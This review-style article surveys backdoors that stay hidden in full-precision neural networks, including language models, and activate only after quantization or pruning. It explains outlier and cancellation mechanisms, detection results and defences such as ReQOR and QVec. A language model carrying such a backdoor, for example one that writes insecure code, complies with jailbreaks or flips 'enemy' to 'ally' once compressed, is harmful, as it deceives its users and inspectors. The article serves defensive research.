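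Egashira and colleagues describe this as the first attack that pruning activates in a language model, which seems right. They also make the broader claim that they investigate "for the first time" whether an attacker can use pruning to trigger malicious behaviour. That is wrong, because Tian and colleagues did so with image classifiers four years earlier. Egashira and colleagues don't cite that paper, and their review of work on images covers pruning only as a defence against backdoors.

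Tian and colleagues had to estimate how much the pruning tool would remove from each layer. The later attack on large language models needs no trigger, and it only has to identify weights near the bottom of the ranking, which are removed at almost any pruning rate.

### Outliers that make quantization act like pruning

In *Widening the Gap*, Zhan, Egashira and colleagues (2026) applied cancellation to quantization again. Their attack exploits how one very large weight can widen the quantization steps for its whole block. Suppose a method allows seven steps on either side of zero. If the largest weight in a block is 0.7, each step is 0.1, and a weight of 0.3 stays 0.3 after rounding. If the attacker raises the largest weight to 7, each step becomes 1, and the 0.3 rounds to zero.

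According to Seo and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues train one part of the network to suppress bad behaviour that the rest has learned. They then plant outliers in that part, so quantization wipes out most of its weights and the suppression fails. The attacker no longer has to work out a safe range for every weight.

Zhan and colleagues report high success rates against AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF's I-quants, three more sophisticated types of quantization on which earlier attacks had failed. Seo and colleagues reran the attack with the released code on two Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model. It worked in eight of nine combinations of model and quantization method, with an average success rate of 68.2% in those eight. The rerun confirms that the mechanism works, but it doesn't test the main advance because it used only INT8, NF4 and FP4, which earlier attacks could already exploit.

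### Does the attacker still have to guess the compression method?

Tian and colleagues' quantization backdoors worked with only one of the two PyTorch quantizers they tried. Attacks on language models now routinely cover several methods at once. The 2024 attack covers three quantization methods, the GGUF attack can cover all nine k-quant types, and the pruning attack covers three pruning methods, though unevenly.

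The attack's effect is much less predictable under quantization methods it wasn't prepared for. In *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*, Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) trained two English-to-Ukrainian translation models to swap friend and foe in military messages, so that "enemy" became "ally". They prepared the attack only for 8-bit quantization, then tested it with three 4-bit methods.

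In the model NLLB-200, the attack swapped 84.0% of the relevant terms at 8 bits, 46.3% under NF4 and 5.1% under the other two methods. In M2M100, the rate fell from 86.4% at 8 bits to between 5% and 7% under all three methods. A variant of the removal step that left some layers untouched raised the rate under NF4 to 71.8% in NLLB-200, but only to 7.3% in M2M100. The test messages were synthetic and followed templates, which may have made the swap easier to learn, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute rates.

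Dardini and colleagues also gave two small language models, the one-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, a right-wing slant meant to appear only after 8-bit quantization. In Llama, the slant disappeared under all three 4-bit methods. In Gemma, it disappeared under NF4 and almost disappeared under the other two.

Liu and Yan found a similar split in a small test of quantization methods that AgentQ was not designed for. The attack succeeded 87% of the time under AWQ and never under GPTQ. AWQ rounds each weight separately, so the ranges still roughly apply. GPTQ adjusts weights to compensate for rounding errors elsewhere, which pushes those weights out of their ranges. The malicious model from before the removal step still worked under GPTQ, so only the attempt to hide the backdoor failed.

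Attackers therefore have to guess less about which method a user will choose, but they still have to guess. One model can cover the few methods that most people use, and outlier injection extends the attack to methods whose rounding an attacker can't calculate in advance. A user who picks an unusual method may escape the attack, but can't know which methods the attacker prepared for.

### Has anyone used this outside the laboratory?

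These studies document no real-world case. The researchers poisoned their own models, and Liu and Yan state that they don't claim any particular public model is poisoned. The lack of documented cases is weak evidence that no such models exist, because the researchers set out to build attacks rather than to search public repositories for them.

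## Why does inspecting the full-precision model fail, and what works instead?

A tester doesn't know the trigger, so a detector has to find signs of a backdoor in the model itself. Tian and colleagues checked their full-precision models with two leading detectors, Neural Cleanse and Meta Neural Trojan Detection (MNTD).

Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger. For each class, it uses gradients to search for the smallest patch that makes the model put any image in that class. This patch is normally large. If one class needs a much smaller patch than the others, such as a small white square, Neural Cleanse reports that class as the attacker's target.

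To train the MNTD detector, Tian and colleagues trained 4,096 models for each type of classifier and set of images, half of them clean and half with various ordinary backdoors. They then trained a second classifier to tell the two groups apart. This classifier takes a whole model as input and gives it a suspicion score.

Neural Cleanse detects a backdoor by reconstructing the unusually small patch that triggers it. In the full-precision model, the white square has no effect, so there is no such patch to find. MNTD has a better chance in principle, because it can detect any other trace that the attacker's training left in the weights.

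### Detection before compression

Tian and colleagues measured detection by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 1 means perfect detection, and 0.5 is no better than guessing. An AUC below 0.5 means the detector more often gives the clean model the higher score.

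The table compares ordinary backdoors with compression-triggered ones. The ranges cover six versions of the attack: the standard and distilled variants, each for quantization, pruning at a known rate and pruning at an unknown rate.

| | MNTD, ordinary | MNTD, compression-triggered | Neural Cleanse, ordinary | Neural Cleanse, compression-triggered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 0.60 | 0.49–0.88 | 0.90 | 0.32–0.76 |
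| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.96 | 0.52–0.92 | 1.00 | 0.42–0.72 |
| CIFAR-10, MobileNet | 0.99 | 0.62–0.90 | 0.80 | 0.20–0.60 |
| GTSRB, VGG-16 | 0.83 | 0.05–0.72 | 0.98 | 0.58–0.74 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 0.01–0.62 | 1.00 | 0.20–1.00 |
| GTSRB, MobileNet | 0.81 | 0.31–0.62 | 0.84 | 0.00–0.38 |

Detection got much worse but still worked in some cases. Neural Cleanse reached AUCs of 0.9 and 1.0 against the standard pruning attacks on ResNet-18 with GTSRB, although the class it rated most suspicious was usually not the attacker's target. MNTD detected even ordinary backdoors poorly on VGG-16 with CIFAR-10 because its classifier never trained properly there.

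Tian and colleagues set the score above which a model is rejected so that at most 10% of clean models would fail. On CIFAR-10, MNTD then caught an average of 73% of models with ordinary backdoors, 66% of those with the standard pruning attack and 38% of those with the distilled one. Backdoors were easiest to detect in MobileNet, where MNTD caught 68% of distilled quantization backdoors and 98% of ordinary ones. Neural Cleanse caught 28% of distilled pruning attacks and 17% of distilled quantization attacks across both datasets, compared with 87% of ordinary backdoors.

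An attacker can run the same detectors before publishing and release only a model that passes, so a 68% chance of getting caught may not deter them.

Each AUC for a compression-triggered attack is based on only five backdoored models and ten clean ones, so one backdoored model shifts Neural Cleanse's detection rate by 20 percentage points. Differences between the attack variants therefore don't mean much. The overall drop is more convincing, because Neural Cleanse's AUC was lower for compression-triggered backdoors than for ordinary ones in 35 of 36 comparisons and equal in the other.

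MNTD's AUCs on GTSRB are close to zero because it gives unusually low scores to models trained for compression, even harmless ones. Tian and colleagues trained some clean models using their usual loss without the trigger terms, and compared them with ordinary clean models. On GTSRB, the AUC was between 0.00 and 0.34. Reversing MNTD's scores would therefore flag harmless models that honest developers had prepared for compression. None of the 4,096 example models had been trained for compression, and including some that had might improve MNTD.

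### Testing the compressed model

Tian and colleagues mainly advise testing the model in the form in which it will run. They compressed the distilled CIFAR-10 models and ran MNTD again. The table shows MNTD's AUC before and after compression.

| | Known pruning rate | Unknown pruning rate | Quantization |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 0.62 → 0.89 | 0.60 → 0.68 | 0.49 → 0.89 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.52 → 1.00 | 0.65 → 1.00 | 0.77 → 0.99 |
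| MobileNet | 0.62 → 1.00 | 0.84 → 1.00 | 0.87 → 1.00 |

Detection was perfect in five of the nine settings. It was weakest for VGG-16 with an unknown pruning rate, where Neural Cleanse did even worse, with an AUC of 0.18. In the other five pruning settings, Neural Cleanse had an AUC between 0.78 and 1.00. An attacker can also design a backdoor to evade a particular detector after compression, although MNTD still detected the version that Tian and colleagues built to evade Neural Cleanse.

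They did not run Neural Cleanse on quantized models, because rounding makes the gradients zero. In *Quantization Blindspots*, Pandey and Ye (2025) ran it and four other detectors on two quantized ResNet-18 models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for GTSRB, but used ordinary backdoors that work at any precision. At full precision, Neural Cleanse caught both backdoors and the other four caught neither. At 8 bits, all five missed both, although the backdoors still worked more than 99% of the time.

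Pandey and Ye therefore recommend scanning before quantization, the opposite of Tian and colleagues' advice. Each recommendation suits a different attack. A scan of the full-precision model can find an ordinary backdoor, but a compression-triggered one is still inactive. A tester checking for both would need to scan the model before and after quantization.

The failure at 8 bits also seems to come from the software format rather than the lost precision. On the full-precision CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse needed a patch of size 215.6 for the target class, compared with a median of 282.1. On the 8-bit model, it arrived at 27.9 for every class, which suggests that the search had failed. At 4 bits, a much coarser precision, it caught the GTSRB backdoor again. For that test, Pandey and Ye rounded the weights to 4 bits but kept the calculations in ordinary 32-bit numbers, so gradients were still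 available. The same method could be tried at 8 bits, but neither study did so. Tian and colleagues suggest that the straight-through estimator could also get around the missing gradients, but they didn't test it.

For language models, where most attacks need no trigger, the tester can use the quantized model and look for bad behaviour, as Egashira and colleagues recommended in 2024. But the tester has to know what to look for, because a test for insecure code will not reveal hidden advertising. Removing the bad behaviour without first identifying it is therefore an attractive alternative.

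### Defences that change the rounding

Quantization attacks need many rounding errors to add up in the same direction, so a deployer can try to disturb them, for example by adding a little random noise to every weight before quantizing. Egashira and colleagues tried this on the attacked Phi-2 model, which without noise wrote secure code only 18.5% of the time at 8 bits. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 raised this to 97.5% and didn't hurt the model's programming score. A tenth as much noise raised it only to 32.6%. Ten times as much noise also stopped the attack, but the programming score fell from 43.6% to 13.8%.

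The right amount of noise therefore lies in a fairly narrow range, and a deployer who doesn't know what the attack does can't easily tell when the noise has worked. Noise also fails against some attacks, such as Hong and colleagues' image backdoor, which survived noise as large as the rounding errors.

EFRAP, Li and colleagues' defence for image classifiers, is more selective. It takes some weights with large rounding errors and rounds them to the second-nearest value instead of the nearest, while trying to preserve each layer's output. In the invented rounding example, the trigger reaches ten weights of 0.16, which all round up to 0.2, for a total of 2.0. If EFRAP rounded four of them down to 0.1, the total would be 1.6, the same as at full precision and below the threshold of 1.8.

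Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026), in *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, apply a similar correction to language models as well as image classifiers. Their method, QVec, first quantizes the model to see how far each weight moves. It then shifts the original weights a little in the opposite direction and quantizes again:

W′ = W − α · (Q(W) − W)

W is the original weights, Q(W) is the quantized weights, and α is the strength of the correction. With α = 0.3, a weight of 0.16 that would round up to 0.2 first drops to 0.148 and then rounds down to 0.1. On an evenly spaced grid, this α changes the rounding only for weights more than about 0.38 of a step from their nearest grid point, so QVec also acts on the weights with the largest rounding errors.

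The example also shows why QVec can damage a model. All ten weights now round down, so the total is 1.0. That total keeps the backdoor inactive, but it is further from the original 1.6 than the 2.0 that normal rounding gives.

Yang and colleagues report that QVec reduces attack success to near zero and preserves accuracy. They choose α by trying several values, discarding those that reduce accuracy too much, and picking the one with the lowest attack success rate. But they also assume that the defender doesn't know the trigger or the attacker's goal, and therefore can't measure attack success. They further assume that the model is quantized with ordinary nearest-value rounding, using software that the attacker hasn't tampered with.

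FlipGuard and QuantGuard, two other defences for language models, appeared in 2026. According to Seo and colleagues, FlipGuard changes the weights with the largest rounding errors and, like QVec, needs feedback about the attack to choose its settings. QuantGuard doesn't need this feedback, but it must optimise the rounding decisions using gradients and about 1,000 harmless sample texts.

### ReQOR: restoring part of the original calculation

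Seo and colleagues' own defence, ReQOR, lets the deployer use the full-precision model as a reference for correcting the quantized one. This works because the attacker made the full-precision model behave well so that it would look clean.

ReQOR runs the quantized model on 50 harmless prompts. At each layer, it feeds the same input to the quantized and full-precision versions of the layer and records how their outputs differ. Using the same input matters, because otherwise the difference would include errors from earlier layers. ReQOR then finds the main patterns, or directions, in these differences and corrects the layer along them:

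repaired output = quantized output + P(full-precision output − quantized output)

P keeps the part of the difference that lies along the chosen directions and discards the rest. The deployer stores the correction as two small matrices per layer, so the full-precision model isn't needed afterwards. Correcting 32 directions per layer increased the average model size from 2.81 to 2.90 gibibytes. Correcting every direction found using the prompts increased it to 4.90 gibibytes, about half the size of the full-precision model.

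Seo and colleagues found that the differences were larger in attacked models than in clean ones, and more concentrated in a few directions. In three test cases, correcting only the strongest direction in each layer stopped the attack completely, whereas correcting 32 random directions left attack success rates of 12% to 85%.

The comparison of defences used four language models with 1.5 to 3 billion weights. It covered three attacks on each model, each with three kinds of bad behaviour, for a total of 36 cases. It also included tests of most of the defences on the outlier attack, which stretches the quantization grid. The table shows attack success rates, averaged over quantization methods, and the change in the quantized model's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test. A dash marks a combination that the comparison left out.

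| | Cases above 10% success (of 36) | Highest success rate (%) | Change in MMLU (points) | Outlier attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 36 | 100.0 | 0 | 68.2 |
| Noise, 0.0001 | 7 | 47.6 | +0.5 to +2.7 | – |
| Noise, 0.001 | 1 | 10.9 | −2.7 to +0.7 | 58.7 |
| QVec | 0 | 6.2 | −11.4 to −4.9 | 65.6 |
| FlipGuard | 9 | 33.1 | −2.9 to −0.4 | – |
| QuantGuard | 1 | 63.0 | −0.3 to +1.4 | 69.4 |
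| ReQOR, 32 directions | 1 | 11.8 | +0.5 to +2.3 | 6.9 |
| ReQOR, all directions | 1 | 11.3 | +0.9 to +3.2 | 0.3 |

QVec suppressed the first three attacks most consistently, but it reduced general ability the most. QuantGuard failed badly against a jailbreak attack on Gemma but otherwise kept attack success rates below 4%. ReQOR raised MMLU scores because it also undoes some of the ordinary damage from quantization.

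The defences differ much more clearly against the outlier attack. When outliers stretch the quantization grid, even the two nearest values can be far from the original weight, so better rounding decisions don't help much. ReQOR can add back what was lost in rounding.

ReQOR's inventors ran these tests of rival methods, and they fixed QVec's strength at 0.3 for every model. Tuning it might have reduced the damage. QERA, a general method for recovering accuracy after quantization, matched ReQOR in one test when they calibrated it on text that the quantized model had generated, so part of ReQOR's advantage may come from the inputs it uses to measure the differences.

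ReQOR can only correct differences that show up on harmless prompts. In the invented rounding example, the clean input scores 1.5 both before and after rounding because the rounding errors cancel out. If they canceled out on every harmless prompt, ReQOR would have nothing to correct and the trigger would still work. That is unlikely by chance, but an attacker could train for it. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to hide the difference on harmless inputs, and the attacks in their comparison had no triggers.

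### Defences for pruned models

Pruning defences are less developed. Egashira and colleagues tested calibrating the pruning method on harmful requests paired with refusals, rather than on ordinary text. With SparseGPT, this cut jailbreak success on three models from 36.0–89.3% to at most 3.7%, but lowered average benchmark scores by 3.6 points. With Wanda, jailbreak success stayed above 86%. SparseGPT probably reduced jailbreaks more because it also uses the calibration data to adjust the weights that remain.

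The researchers also tried restoring some of the pruned weights. The attack hides the bad behaviour with a small group of weights that pruning removes, so restoring those weights should hide it again. When the researchers did this, the attack's success rate fell to between 0% and 14.0%. But a real user doesn't know which weights the attacker chose. When the researchers instead restored the lowest-ranked 5% of the published model's weights, the attack still succeeded 34.0% to 75.3% of the time in five of six tests.

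Fine-tuning the pruned Qwen2.5 model on ordinary instructions did not remove the jailbreak behaviour either. Adding refusals to the training data nearly eliminated it after five training steps, but the user must know which behaviour to correct.

For image models, Yang (2026), in *Logit Margin Repulsion for Backdoor Defense*, reports a defence that works against both quantization- and pruning-triggered backdoors.

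Researchers had earlier proposed pruning as a defense against backdoors. Fine-Pruning, which Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg introduced in 2018, deletes neurons that stay mostly inactive on clean inputs, because a backdoor may depend on them, and then fine-tunes the model. If the deleted neurons were keeping a pruning-triggered backdoor inactive, deleting them could activate it. The fine-tuning might still remove the backdoor, depending on the attack.

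### Who should test the compressed versions?

Deployers often compress a model because they have little computing power, so they may not be able to run these tests. Tian and colleagues suggest that whoever distributes the model should test it in a range of compressed forms and publish a list of the forms tested. Deployers who stay within that range would know that someone had checked their version. In 2024, Egashira and colleagues made a similar proposal to model-sharing sites, describing thorough testing and defence as "entirely absent" from popular ones such as Hugging Face.

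Tian and colleagues also suggest that deployers use unusual compression methods and change them often. They concede that this does not guarantee protection, and that new methods are expensive to develop and may not compress the model well enough.

Even a distributor's test covers only the quantizer and hardware it used. Tian and colleagues' quantization backdoors worked with only one of PyTorch's two quantizers, so a distributor who tested only the PC version could approve a model whose backdoor works on phones.
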